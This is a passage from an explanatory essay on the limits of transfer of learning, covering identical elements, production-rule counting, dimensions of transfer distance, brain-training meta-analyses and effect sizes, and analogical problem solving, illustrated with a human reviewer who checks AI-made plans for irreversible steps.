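# Limits of transfer from trained concepts to new judgment tasks

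## What transfer of learning is and how it is measured

Transfer of learning is the effect of learning one task on performance of another. For example, someone who already drives a car learns to drive a truck faster than someone who has never driven. Psychologists have run experiments on transfer since about 1900. They were motivated by education, since pupils learn from exercise books and simplified problems, and teachers hope they will use what they learn at home and at work. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, judged that this transfer very often fails to occur.

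Anyone who trains judgment hopes it will carry over to new cases. Suppose a trainer is teaching a reviewer, who must accept, reject or question plans made by an AI system. The trainer wants the reviewer to spot plans that make it impossible to return to the old arrangement before the new one has been shown to work. The trainer picks forty clear examples, all of them plans to move a company's records to new software, in which some step erases the old copy before anybody has checked the new one. By the fortieth plan, the reviewer finds the step immediately. The next plan changes how a hospital buys its medicines. It erases nothing, but the old supplier will close its production line once the hospital's orders stop, a month before the new supplier's first delivery. No published experiment appears to have tested exactly whether the reviewer would see the fault in this plan, so any answer has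 to draw on studies of other learners and other tasks.

Psychologists call the problem a person learned from the "source" and the new problem used to test that learning the "target." For the driver, the car is the source and the truck is the target. For the reviewer, the software plans are the source and the hospital plan is the target. Teaching cases chosen because they show a concept clearly, like the forty, are curated examples.

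Surface features are the topic, objects and wording of a problem, which can change without changing its solution. Deep structure is the set of relations that determine the solution. Splitting a restaurant bill among six friends and sharing a bag of sweets among six children differ on the surface, but the same division solves both. Test designers use this distinction. In *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy*, an experiment with physiotherapy learners, four of the test cases had new stories about the patient's complaint but needed the same treatment as the cases the learners had studied. In the reviewer's example, software and erased files are surface features, and the early loss of the ability to go back is deep structure. A reviewer who has retained only the deep structure has a schema, a general description of a type of problem, abstracted from particular cases.

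Near transfer is transfer to a task that closely resembles the trained one, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of car whose engine is much like the old. Far transfer is transfer to a task that shares little with the trained one in content or setting. Perkins and Salomon's example is a chess player who applies the principle of controlling the centre to politics. They add that "near" and "far" are intuitive notions with no agreed unit of distance. Definitions also differ. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, classify transfer by subject matter, so studying algebra to improve at geometry is near transfer and studying algebra to improve in Chinese is far transfer. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) instead gives transfer from school subjects to settings outside school as its example of far transfer. A pupil who uses classroom fractions to halve a recipe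 at home therefore shows near transfer by the first definition and far transfer by the second.

Negative transfer occurs when earlier learning harms performance on a new task. People studying a second language, for example, carry over the word order and sounds of their first. Perkins and Salomon treat negative transfer as a minor worry for education because learners correct it with experience. That is reasonable for language students, whom listeners correct every day. But a reviewer who has come to equate the fault with erased files might approve the hospital plan more readily than an untaught colleague would, and might never learn of the mistake.

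### From formal discipline to identical elements

Educators long assumed that transfer was broad. The doctrine of formal discipline held that subjects such as Latin and geometry strengthen the mind, much as exercise strengthens a muscle, so that it does better at everything. Taatgen's *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (2013) traces the idea to Plato's *Republic*. In *Formal Discipline*, Bennett (1907) described it as the belief that mental power is "a sort of entity which could be turned in any direction", and heard it in everyday remarks, for example that a man "had had good mental training".

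In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), the psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth tested the doctrine on six people. The participants first estimated the areas of a large set of paper shapes, with only a card showing three squares of known size to help them. They then practised on rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres, seeing the true area after every guess, until they had become good at it, which took some of them one or two thousand guesses. Finally, they repeated the first test. If judging areas were one mental power, practice on rectangles should have improved their estimates for triangles and circles too.

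By the end of training, each person's average error on the practised rectangles was between 0.4 and 4 square centimetres. On triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar size, it was between 5 and 21. Four of the six people had improved on these other shapes, one of them a great deal, but two had become worse, with errors 18 and 75 percent larger than before training. Part of the gap arose because people received feedback during training but not during the test. Thorndike and Woodworth could check this because the test also included rectangles of the practised shape, judged without feedback. Compared with their starting errors, five of the six did better on these rectangles than on the other shapes.

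Further experiments with lines and weights gave uneven results. One person practised on lines of half an inch to an inch and a half until the error had fallen to 22 percent of its starting level, but the same person's total error on lines of six to twelve inches rose from 7.5 inches to 11. Another person, trained on the six-to-twelve-inch lines, cut the total error on still longer lines from 31 inches to 9. Thorndike and Woodworth reasoned that if training strengthened a general power of discrimination, the benefit should have been widespread and fairly even, because everyone followed the same training plan, but it was not.

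They proposed the theory of identical elements, which holds that practice on one task improves another "only where identical elements are concerned" in both. An element could be a piece of knowledge or a habit. The person who improved most on the unpractised shapes had noticed that their guesses were consistently off in one direction and had learned to correct for it, which helps with a circle as much as with a rectangle. Another participant began with little idea of how big a square centimetre is, and had an average error of 22.7 square centimetres on four small test shapes. Most of the improvement came from learning the size of the unit, since looking at sample squares for two minutes reduced the error to 8.8, and 28 rounds of training on rectangles then reduced it to 6.0.

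These experiments tested only a handful of people, and Thorndike and Woodworth themselves called them rough. According to Perkins and Salomon, Thorndike later compared pupils who had studied Latin with pupils who had not, and found that Latin gave no advantage in other subjects.

An early objection came from a 1908 experiment by Charles Judd, described in *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*. Schoolboys threw darts at a target under water, where refraction makes the target appear to be somewhere else. Judd explained refraction to half of them. At first the explanation made no real difference. Then Judd changed the depth of the water, and the boys who knew the principle adjusted better. They had transferred a general idea about light, which is more abstract than a habit of aiming.

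One can still call that idea an identical element, as Perkins and Salomon do. They note that an element may be as abstract as what branching arteries share with an electricity network, which is the need to deliver something to every point of a region. But this flexibility can make the theory circular. The National Academies' *Transfer*, a review of research on training, points out that the reasoning is circular if one first observes transfer and then infers which elements the tasks must have shared. Naming the elements in advance is hard, because appearances can mislead most people about which tasks share them. People who practised a kind of arithmetic with letters (does A + 2 = C?) for twelve sessions of nearly 500 problems cut their time per counting step from 486 milliseconds to 45, but with ten new letters they fell back almost to where they had begun. Bilingual speakers who had practised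 an English or German sentence by saying it twelve times, as fast as they could, then said it just as fast in their other language, although this required entirely different mouth movements.

### Counting the elements

In work published in 1985 and extended in a 1989 book, Singley and Anderson proposed a way to specify the elements beforehand. Their unit was the production rule, an if-then step that gives the action to take under certain conditions, such as "If the light is red and the car is moving, brake." To predict transfer, a researcher lists all the rules a person needs for each of two tasks and counts how many occur in both.

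Singley and Anderson tried this on three text-editing programs, two line editors and a screen editor, which people learned in varying order. They wrote a set of 107 rules that could reproduce the editing done in all three. Some rules applied to every program, some to two, and the rest to only one.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose a typist who knows an old program moves to a new one and has ten corrections to make in a text. The new program needs five rules.

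| Rule in the new program | Uses in ten corrections | Known from the old program? |
|---|---|---|
| If corrections remain on the marked page, take the next one | 10 | yes |
| If a correction is chosen, find its place in the text | 10 | yes |
| If the cursor is elsewhere, press an arrow key | 30 | no |
| If the cursor is on the wrong word, delete one letter | 40 | no |
| If the wrong word is gone, type the right one | 10 | yes |

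The typist already knows three of the five rules, or 60 percent. But Singley and Anderson also took into account how often a person uses each rule. Of the 100 rule uses in the table, 30 involve known rules, so the predicted saving is 30 percent. If a complete beginner needs 100 minutes to reach a given speed in the new program, the typist should need about 70. The researcher then times both and compares the real saving with the predicted one. Because the prediction comes before the timing, the reasoning is no longer circular.

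The National Academies report strong support for the method's central prediction, that people save time on a second program to the extent that they already know its rules. But Taatgen notes that when people moved from the line editors to the screen editor, the count of shared rules predicted 33 percent transfer and they showed 62 percent, so the count missed about half of what they carried over. Taatgen proposes breaking the rules into much smaller steps, such as moving or comparing a single piece of information, whatever it is about, so that tasks with different contents can still share steps. This fit the editor data better. It also allows for far transfer in principle, though the evidence that practice on memory and attention tasks improves unrelated ones is weak.

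Production rules also explain some otherwise puzzling failures. A rule fires only when its "if" part matches the situation, and people tend to form conditions that are too narrow. The reviewer may have learned "if a step erases the old copy before anyone has checked the new one, object". The same objection applies to the hospital plan, but the plan doesn't match the rule's condition. A rule learned for one task may also not help with the reverse task. The National Academies cite experiments in which people learning the programming language LISP practised working out what code does. They got better at that but no better at writing code, and learners who practised writing code showed the opposite pattern. In another study, people trained to recognise correct flight paths got better at recognising them but not at producing them. Skill in making plans and skill in judging them may therefore overlap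 less than expected.

### Nine dimensions of distance

Counting rules is useful only when someone can write down every step of a task. Nobody can do that for most judgments, so researchers need another way to describe how far apart two judgment tasks are. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that a century of dispute over far transfer had gone unresolved because researchers never specified the ways a target can be far from its source. They proposed nine dimensions, three for the content of what a person transfers and six for the context.

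Learned skill, the first content dimension, runs from a specific procedure, such as the steps for filling in one form, to a general principle. Performance change is the kind of improvement the researcher looks for, which may be speed, accuracy or a better choice of approach. This choice of measure can determine whether transfer appears positive or negative. In one of Thorndike and Woodworth's word-marking experiments, a person practised marking every word that contained two particular letters, and was then tested on other letter pairs. The time fell from 655 seconds to 482, which is positive transfer, but errors rose from 12 to 28, which is negative transfer.

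Memory demands, the third, concern how much the person must supply without help. In the easiest tasks, the person is told which skill to use, as in an exam headed "Quadratic equations", and only has to carry it out. In harder ones, the person must recognise which of several known skills fits, or recall the right one with no prompt, as when given a plan with no heading.

The six context dimensions are easiest to see in an example. Take an accounting trainee who learns in a classroom to spot forged invoices:

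| Context dimension | What changes | Close to the lesson | Far from the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | the subject matter | invoices from another trade | forged laboratory records |
| Physical context | the place | the same classroom | a client's warehouse |
| Temporal context | time since the lesson | the same afternoon | two years later |
| Functional context | what the task is for | a graded exercise | paying the household bills |
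| Social context | who else takes part | working alone | a meeting with the client |
| Modality | the form of the material | a printed invoice | a supplier's account by telephone |

The halved recipe is close to the lesson in knowledge domain but far from it in physical and functional context, so there is no need to classify it as simply near or far.

From this Barnett and Ceci concluded that estimating a single effect size for far transfer is misguided. An effect size measures how much difference a treatment made, and reviewers often average it over many studies. Suppose that ten studies test people in the classroom a day after a lesson and find a benefit of 0.6, while two test them at work a year later and find none. The average is 0.5, which describes neither situation. If researchers then run ten more classroom studies with the same result, the average rises to about 0.55, even though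 the benefit in each situation is unchanged. The average therefore depends on which experiments researchers found convenient to run. In Barnett and Ceci's reading of the literature, there was substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but critical conditions for many key questions remained untested.

The scheme has limits. Even with only two levels on each dimension, it has 512 combinations, so most will never be studied. It also doesn't show whether a new subject hinders transfer more than a two-year delay does. And somebody has to judge the distances. The Learning Scientists' *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer*, from March 2026, discusses new work by the psychologist David Menendez in which the similarity learners perceive between problems predicts whether they transfer. Two problems that an expert considers similar may look unrelated to a beginner, so near transfer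 for the expert may be far transfer for the beginner.

Researchers have only partly adopted the dimensions. *A Special Issue Introduction* (2026), which opens a collection of articles on cognitive psychology in education, still uses the six contexts to distinguish near from far transfer. But Dinsmore and colleagues (2014) cite a review of educational studies from 2003 to 2009, which found that the studies often did not define transfer. LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning*, still see little agreement on when skills generalise. They attribute this partly to the word "context", which can mean the physical surroundings to a memory researcher and a set of response rules to someone who studies cognitive control.

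### What a sound experiment needs

In the simplest transfer experiment, people learn something and then try a new task. This proves very little, because they might have done just as well without the teaching. A pre-test, given before training, shows where each person started, but people often improve on a test merely by taking it twice. Thorndike and Woodworth saw this in 1901, when they gave three of their word-marking tests twice to eight people who had no training in between. The second time, they were 5, 9 and 14 percent faster on the three tests, though they also missed more words. If a trained group speeds up by 10 percent, that gain has to be compared with the gains of the untrained group. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* (2025) says that studies of brain training often overlook the difference between practice effects, which are gains on the trained tasks themselves, and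 transfer to tasks that nobody practised.

A sound experiment therefore randomly assigns people to a training group or a comparison group. People who have trained for a month expect to improve and may try harder on the final test, unlike people who have only waited. To match expectation and effort, an active control group does a different but equally engaging activity. Souders, Boot and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for Narrow Transfer after Short-Term Cognitive Training in Older Adults*, randomly assigned sixty older adults to either a set of brain-training games or ordinary word and number puzzles. Both groups used tablets and were asked to complete thirty 45-minute sessions within a month. Any advantage for the games then has to come from something the puzzles lacked.

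LaFollette and colleagues had 241 people play a game in which the colour and size of objects signalled things such as speed and value. In one version the signals kept their meaning, and in the other the meanings changed every fifty moves. After five rounds, half of the players switched versions and the rest continued with the same one, which gave a baseline for the sixth round. Switching to the changing version disrupted performance.

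The final test should also be given without telling people that it relates to what they learned earlier, because a reviewer at work gets no such hint. If the experimenter says "now use what you learned this morning", the test shows whether people can apply a concept once they are told it applies. Spontaneous transfer, the use of earlier learning without being told, is a stricter standard, and results on the two can differ widely. In the best-known studies, which use a medical puzzle called the radiation problem, few people used a helpful story they had just read until they got a hint.

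The delay before testing matters for a similar reason. Minutes after a lesson, the concept is still in mind, and almost any problem will remind the learner of it. A test some weeks later, in another room and apparently about something else, is closer to what a trainer wants to know. A test of judgment must also include some sound cases, because a reviewer who objects to every plan would get full marks on a test made up only of faulty ones.

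### Reading Hedges' g

Studies score their tests on different scales, so researchers convert the results to a common one. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The calculation takes three steps, where M stands for a group's average score, s for its standard deviation and n for the number of people in it:

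pooled s = √[ ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ]

d = (M₁ − M₂) / pooled s

g = d × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

*Boundary conditions of collaborative learning using worked-examples* (2026) reports an experiment in which learners studied solved problems either together or alone, then took a far-transfer test. On complex tasks for which learners had a good deal of prior knowledge, those who had worked together averaged 46.24 points (SD 16.62), and those who had worked alone averaged 32.41 (SD 20.95). The published statistics imply about 33 people in each group. With equal groups, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of 16.62² and 20.95², or 18.91. Dividing the difference of 13.83 points by 18.91 gives d = 0.73. Multiplying by the correction factor, 1 − 3/255 or 0.988, gives g = 0.72.

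By a common rule of thumb, an effect size (g) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of about 0.7 means that the average person in the better group outscored about 76 percent of the other group. At a g of 0.1 that figure is 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if the groups did not differ. Multiplying g by the standard deviation converts it back into the units of the task. If untaught reviewers catch 10 of 20 faulty plans on average, with a standard deviation of 4, training with a g of 0.5 would help them catch two more on average.

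With only 33 people per group, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.72 is wide. It runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.2, so the data fit a small benefit about as well as a very large one. The same experiment made three other comparisons between working together and working alone, on simpler tasks or with less prior knowledge, and the same calculation gives 0.12, 0.06 and 0.00 for those. Across all four comparisons, the advantage of working together was not statistically significant, and quoting only the 0.72 would mean reporting the best of four results.

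## Why training memory and attention does not improve untrained reasoning

Brain-training programmes give people repeated practice on memory, attention or speed tasks in the hope of improving their thinking in general. According to the doctrine of formal discipline, studying Latin had much the same benefit. Both are based on the idea that practising one task enlarges a general mental capacity, which then improves performance on every other task that draws on it.

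Researchers have most often tried to train working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly and work with it, as in multiplying 17 by 6 without paper. Reviewers also use it to judge plans, for example when they compare step nine with a condition in step two. If training working memory improved the reasoning that depends on it, a month of memory games would make someone better at judging plans without any teaching about plans.

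People with a large working memory also tend to do well on reasoning tests and at work, which gives some reason to hope that training memory would improve reasoning. But this correlation doesn't show that raising one would raise the other. A higher score on a memory test also doesn't prove that memory capacity has grown, just as someone who memorizes an eye chart will score better without seeing any better.

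### The 2008 claim and a failed replication

In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that memory practice had raised fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems where earlier knowledge is little help. In a typical test of it, people choose the piece that completes a pattern. Half of the roughly 70 young adults in the study practised a task called the dual n-back for about 25 minutes a day, over 8 to 19 days. In an n-back task, a person follows a series of items and responds whenever the current item matches the one n places earlier. If n is 2, the second K in the series K, R, K is a match. The dual version runs two series at once, one of spoken letters and one of positions on a screen, and n rises as the person improves.

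The trained half gained more on the intelligence test than the untrained half, and people who trained longer gained more. Jaeggi and colleagues concluded that "it is possible to improve Gf [fluid intelligence] without practicing the testing tasks themselves" (quoted in Gobet and Sala, *Cognitive Training*).

The untrained half had no substitute activity, so the gain may have been a placebo effect. In 2013 Thomas Redick and colleagues tested this with a little over 70 young adults in three groups. Two groups trained for twenty sessions, one on dual n-back and the other on searching for targets on a screen, and the third had no training. Everyone took a range of tests, including several of fluid intelligence. The n-back group became much better at the n-back but gained no advantage on any of the other tests. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019)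 lists this among several studies that found much smaller effects than the early studies did, or none.

### Why groups of twenty are too small

One failed replication with about 25 people per group can't rule out a small benefit. Sala and colleagues found that the typical study of cognitive training had only about 20 people per group. The number needed depends on d, the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. For an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5 percent level, the approximate formula is:

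people per group = 15.7 / d²

A study needs about 20 people per group to detect a training gain of 0.90 standard deviations, which would be an enormous gain in intelligence from a few weeks of games. Detecting a more realistic gain of 0.30 takes about 175 people per group, and almost no study in the field has been that large.

With 20 people per group and a true effect of 0.30, only about 15 percent of experiments would reach significance. Those that did would exaggerate the benefit, because with groups this small the measured difference has to be at least about 0.64 to be significant, more than twice the true effect. Even if the training did nothing, a few experiments would still come out positive by chance.

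Chance can also make it look as if some programmes work and others don't. Gobet and Sala describe a teaching example in which a computer drew the results of thirty simulated studies at random from a population where job satisfaction and commitment to an employer had a correlation of 0.33. The studies averaged about 40 people each, and their correlations ran from −0.10 to 0.56. The link was significant in 83 percent of the studies labelled as coming from large organisations, against 50 percent of those from small ones. This difference arose by chance, but a reader might take it for an effect of organisation size.

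### What the pooled studies show

A meta-analysis reduces this noise by averaging many studies, with more weight for the larger ones. Sala and colleagues went a step further and combined fourteen meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and 21,968 participants. Every study they included had a control group and a test before training, and measured transfer with actual tests rather than people's own reports of improvement. The results, in Hedges' g, were:

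| Training and test | All studies, uncorrected | Corrected for publication bias | Active control groups only | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-memory training, memory tests (near transfer) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working-memory training, other tests such as reasoning and language (far transfer) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All programmes, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

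After the corrections, far transfer disappears and near transfer shrinks to an effect size of 0.19. With an effect of that size, the average trained person scores higher on memory tests than about 58 percent of the comparison group.

To correct for placebo effects, Sala and colleagues repeated the analysis using only studies with active control groups. They did not count watching videos or filling in questionnaires as active. For working-memory training, this alone reduced far transfer from 0.12 to 0.03. An earlier meta-analysis of n-back training had reported a gain of 0.24 in fluid intelligence, but the gain disappeared when other researchers looked only at the studies with active controls. Most of the apparent benefit therefore seems to come from expectation, attention or effort.

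Publication bias arises because journals are more likely to print positive results. A large study will probably be published whatever it finds, but a small one may stay in a drawer unless it happens to find a big effect. As a result, the smaller the published studies, the larger their effects tend to be. The main correction draws a line through this relationship and extends it to an imaginary study so large that it has no sampling error:

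measured effect = a + b × standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a study's result, and a is the corrected effect. Suppose that published studies with about 22 people per group (a standard error of 0.30) find an average benefit of 0.40, while those with about 200 per group (a standard error of 0.10) find 0.15. The line through these two points gives a = 0.025 at a standard error of zero, so almost none of the benefit in the small studies is real. When this line indicated a real effect, Sala and colleagues usually switched to a version that uses the squared standard error, which makes a smaller correction.

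Where no corrected estimate was clearly above zero, Sala and colleagues used the one closest to zero, and they concede that any such choice is partly arbitrary. But the rule didn't always work against training. For action video games, one corrected estimate was −0.42, which would mean that the games do serious harm, and the rule replaced it with −0.01. The conclusion hardly depends on the correction, because the studies with active controls average only 0.04 without it.

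Supporters of a particular activity may object that an average hides the one programme that works. Sala and colleagues also reported the far-transfer results for each programme other than working-memory training:

| Programme | Samples | Uncorrected effect | Samples with active controls | Effect after both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action video games, adults | 32 | 0.08 | 25 | −0.01 |
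| Other video games, adults | 16 | 0.15 | 6 | 0.00 |
| Video games, older adults | 10 | 0.04 | 4 | −0.03 |
| Music lessons, children | 36 | 0.19 | 18 | −0.02 |
| Chess lessons, children | 9 | 0.13 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Games with physical exercise, mostly older adults | 11 | 0.15 | 8 | −0.02 |

The effects of these programmes differ from one another by no more than chance would produce. The evidence on chess is limited, though. Before correction for publication bias, the three samples with active controls gave an effect of 0.05 (95 percent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.25), so a small benefit remains possible. Three chess studies are too few to support Sala and colleagues' claim that the lack of far transfer is "an invariant of human cognition".

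Nearly all of these outcomes are test scores, and a programme might help with real tasks that the tests miss. Sport is one place to check, because clubs buy devices meant to speed up perception and decisions. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (Fransen, 2024), an opinion article, cites a review of commercial training devices in which only four studies measured anything like real-world performance, and only one of those concerned sport. In that study, coaches rated nine trained footballers higher than seven players in an active control group for passing, but not for dribbling or shooting. Sixteen players from one team are weak evidence, and improvement in one skill out of three could easily be chance.

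### The dispute over music

The most detailed challenge to these results comes from Bigand and Tillmann (2021), who in *Near and far transfer* reanalysed a later meta-analysis of music lessons by Sala and Gobet, covering 54 studies and 6,984 children. Sala and Gobet had found an overall benefit of 0.18, which fell to 0.06 in studies with active controls. Bigand and Tillmann objected that some of those control groups had practised the skill being tested. In several studies, for instance, the control children had lessons in the sounds of speech before both groups took a test on them. If the music group does as well as the control group in such a comparison, that may be a sign of far transfer rather than evidence against it.

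This criticism is fair, because a control activity should not teach the answers to the test. Bigand and Tillmann removed the 21 most lopsided comparisons, then the studies without a pre-test, and finally seven results with an unusually strong influence on the average. They then found a benefit of 0.23, which they describe as small but significant.

But that figure still includes many studies whose control groups had no substitute activity. For studies with active controls, Bigand and Tillmann's supplementary analyses give 0.13 after the first removal, 0.15 after the second and 0.17 after the third. Only the last, based on 17 studies, is statistically significant by their main method. They also chose what to remove after the results were known. Music may therefore be an exception to the null result, with a benefit of perhaps 0.15, which would move an average child to about the 56th percentile.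 However, the outcomes in this meta-analysis range from reading and speech sounds to mathematics and memory, so a higher average does not necessarily mean better reasoning.

### Speed training and dementia

The ACTIVE trial, which began in the United States in 1998, is much larger than most studies of brain training. It randomly assigned 2,802 older adults to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to an untrained control group. According to *Chronic pain and subjective memory problems are dynamic risk factors*, a later study of the same participants, each course had ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five to six weeks. The memory group learned mnemonic strategies, the reasoning group worked out the patterns in series, and the speed group practised finding things on a screen in less and less time. Some participants also had booster sessions about one and three years later.

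In February 2026, Coe, Miller and colleagues published *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, a follow-up based on health insurance records. People who had speed training with boosters had a 25 percent lower risk of a dementia diagnosis than the control group. Shi Chunmei reports for the Taiwanese outlet SETN (2026) that the researchers found records for 2,021 participants, and that 40 percent of the boosted speed group had a diagnosis, compared with 49 percent of the controls. Hedrih (2026) notes in *Cognitive processing speed training may have the potential to delay dementia* that memory training, reasoning training and speed training without boosters had no significant effect.

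The trial had a large sample and a long follow-up, and it measured diagnoses, which matter far more than test scores. Its weak point is the control group, whose members knew they were getting no training. Boosters also went only to people who had completed at least eight of the first ten sessions, while the control group included people who would have dropped out, and people who attend reliably may be healthier to begin with. This difference can't easily explain the whole result, because people in the memory and reasoning groups qualified for boosters in the same way, and neither group had a significant benefit. But the trial compared three kinds of training, each with and without boosters, to the control group, and only one of these six comparisons was positive.

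Supporters also point to benefits in daily life. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels*, a brain-imaging study of older adults, cites research in which speed training reduced at-fault car crashes by 48 percent. Speed training and driving both require people to spot things quickly, so this would be transfer between tasks that share an obvious element.

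Even if the dementia result is correct, it would show that one kind of training can delay dementia, but not that training helps healthy people reason better. ACTIVE also tested reasoning practice, which did not reduce dementia.

### Gains in children's arithmetic

Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) challenge this claim more directly in *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children*. They randomly assigned nine-year-olds at a school in China to memory training, a sliding-block puzzle or ordinary lessons, and 89 children completed the study. In the memory game, children remembered which dishes to deliver to which numbered tables, sometimes in reverse order or with distractions. After six daily sessions, the memory-training group solved 7.5 more problems on a 38-item arithmetic test than before, while the other two groups did not improve. All three groups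 improved on a test of rough estimation, with no significant difference between them.

A gain of 7.5 problems is about 0.65 standard deviations, which is large for six sessions. But by the formula above, groups of 30 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.72 or more, so a significant result in a study of this size is likely to overstate the benefit. The control activity was also a poor match, because the memory game became harder each day and gave children tips after mistakes, such as grouping several digits into one unit, while the puzzle went back to its easiest level every morning. The final tests came within two days of the last session, so nobody knows whether the gain lasted.

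Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a larger memory from that of better strategies. The results suggest better strategies, or at least something narrow. A child who has practised keeping digits in order and grouping them has learned something useful for adding 715 and 42. That is what the theory of identical elements predicts, and it would also explain why estimation showed no special gain.

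A much larger study by Berger, Fehr and colleagues (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025) is harder to dismiss. It included more than 500 first-graders in Germany, some of whom had five weeks of working-memory training in place of ordinary lessons. About a year later, the trained children did better in geometry, reading and a test of fluid intelligence. The sample was large enough to detect modest effects. But the control group had ordinary lessons rather than another new computer activity, so a placebo effect remains possible. If a replication with an active control group found the same gains, the case against far transfer would need revision, at least for children of six and seven.

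### Where the chain breaks

Practice on memory tasks improves scores on memory tests. Syed, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults*, combined six meta-analyses of randomised trials and found an average gain of 0.34 in working memory. The trials covered memory practice, mindfulness, exercise and video games, and no method was clearly better than the others. So either working memory capacity grows but doesn't help with other tasks, or people get better at memory tests without any growth in capacity.

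Sala and colleagues favour the second explanation. Working memory and reasoning are closely related, so they argue that a real increase in capacity should have raised reasoning scores as well. As a rough calculation, if the correlation between the two is 0.5 and entirely causal, a gain of 0.19 in working memory should produce a gain of about 0.10 in reasoning. When they pooled all the far-transfer results of working-memory training with active controls, they found a gain of 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.07. The predicted gain is outside that interval. This doesn't settle the matter, because a correlation of 0.3 would predict a gain of 0.06, which is inside it.

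Rennie and Astle (2025), in *Up, down, and all around*, provide more direct evidence from nearly identical tasks. They showed 168 adults a set of coloured arrows for just over half a second. After a one-second pause, one arrow reappeared with a slightly different colour and angle. One group practised judging which way the angle had changed, another the colour, and a third both, while a control group practised remembering strings of digits. Everyone had twelve sessions. The colour and angle groups saw the same kind of display and differed only in the question they answered. If practice enlarges a general visual memory, each of these groups should have improved on the other's question.

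| Group | Accuracy on angle, compared with the digit group | Accuracy on colour, compared with the digit group |
|---|---|---|
| Practised angle | +2.5 points | −2.0 points |
| Practised colour | −0.2 points | +6.2 points |
| Practised both | +2.1 points | +2.4 points |

Neither group became more accurate on the other's question, although Rennie and Astle had expected some transfer. People who had practised angles were slightly worse at colours than people who had practised digits, though this negative transfer was only just statistically significant. Most groups did become faster on the versions they hadn't practised, and people trained on colour did better on angles when a test asked about both. The study also lost data to technical faults. Still, the accuracy results suggest that people learned to notice and remember a particular feature rather than to remember more in general.

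The first step in the chain, that practice enlarges a general capacity, therefore seems to be wrong. People mostly learn the task they practice and some methods for doing it, which help only with other tasks that can use them. Memory games are thus a poor way to train reviewers, even though reviewing plans takes a good deal of memory.

### Why concepts are a different case

Teaching a concept doesn't depend on this chain. A lesson on steps that can't be undone gives the reviewer new knowledge about plans without changing their memory capacity. In Judd's experiment, knowing about refraction helped the boys even though nobody had trained their general attention or aim. Null results from n-back training are therefore weak evidence about whether such knowledge can transfer.

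Sala and colleagues would probably be cautious here, since they recommend that schools and professional courses concentrate on knowledge of particular subjects rather than on "general and allegedly transferable skills". But a concept such as irreversibility is much narrower than working memory and much broader than knowledge of software or hospitals. Studies of brain training did not test anything of that kind.

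Concepts can also fail to help because people don't recall them when they apply. A month of memory games gives a reviewer nothing specific to apply to the hospital plan. A reviewer who has learned about losing the option to reverse a decision has something to apply, but it will help only if they recall it when a supplier closes its production line.

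## Why people fail to notice that a learned concept applies

To apply a lesson about irreversible steps to the hospital plan, a reviewer who has learned it must first notice that it is relevant, then recall it and match the parts of the old case to parts of the new one. The old supplier corresponds to the old copy of the records, and the new supplier's first delivery corresponds to the check on the new software. Finally, the reviewer must adapt the remedy. A software team can leave the old files alone for another month, but the old supplier's factory would close if orders stopped, so the hospital would have to keep buying from it.

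Any of these steps can fail. A reviewer who doesn't notice the connection may treat the plan as a question about the price of medicines. Another may notice it but recall only something vague about deleted files. A third may recall the lesson well but map it badly, and approve the plan because nobody erases the hospital's own records. A reviewer who maps it correctly but can't adapt it may recommend a backup copy, which can't protect a factory.

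The first three reviewers would all approve the plan, so experimenters can't tell from the answers alone which step went wrong. To find out, they supply one of the steps themselves and see whether people then succeed.

### The fortress and the tumour

The best-known experiments of this kind use the radiation problem, which the psychologist Karl Duncker devised. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue they pass through. Weak rays would harm neither. How can a doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour and spare the tissue?

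One good answer to Duncker's tumour problem is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 2 of his 42 participants thought of it, both after prompting. Part of the difficulty is that people don't think of rays as divisible. More people found the answer when Duncker wrote "particles" instead of "rays".

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) uses a story with the same deep structure but entirely different surface features. A general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country, where many roads meet. The roads have mines that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all reach the fortress at the same time.

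In their first three experiments, Gick and Holyoak told people that the earlier story might help and let them look at it again. All ten people who read about the divided army proposed converging rays, and none of the ten who read no story did. An experimenter had talked with these participants and prompted them, so Gick and Holyoak repeated the test with printed booklets. 76 percent of the people with the story found the solution, compared with 8 percent of those without it. Most people can therefore apply the army story to the ray problem when they are told it might help.

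How well people apply the story to the new problem depends on how closely the two problems correspond. In another version of the story, the general still sends small groups down every road, but he does it because a dictator wants a parade that the whole country can see. The solution is the same, but the problem is quite different. Of the people who read this version, 49 percent found the converging-rays solution.

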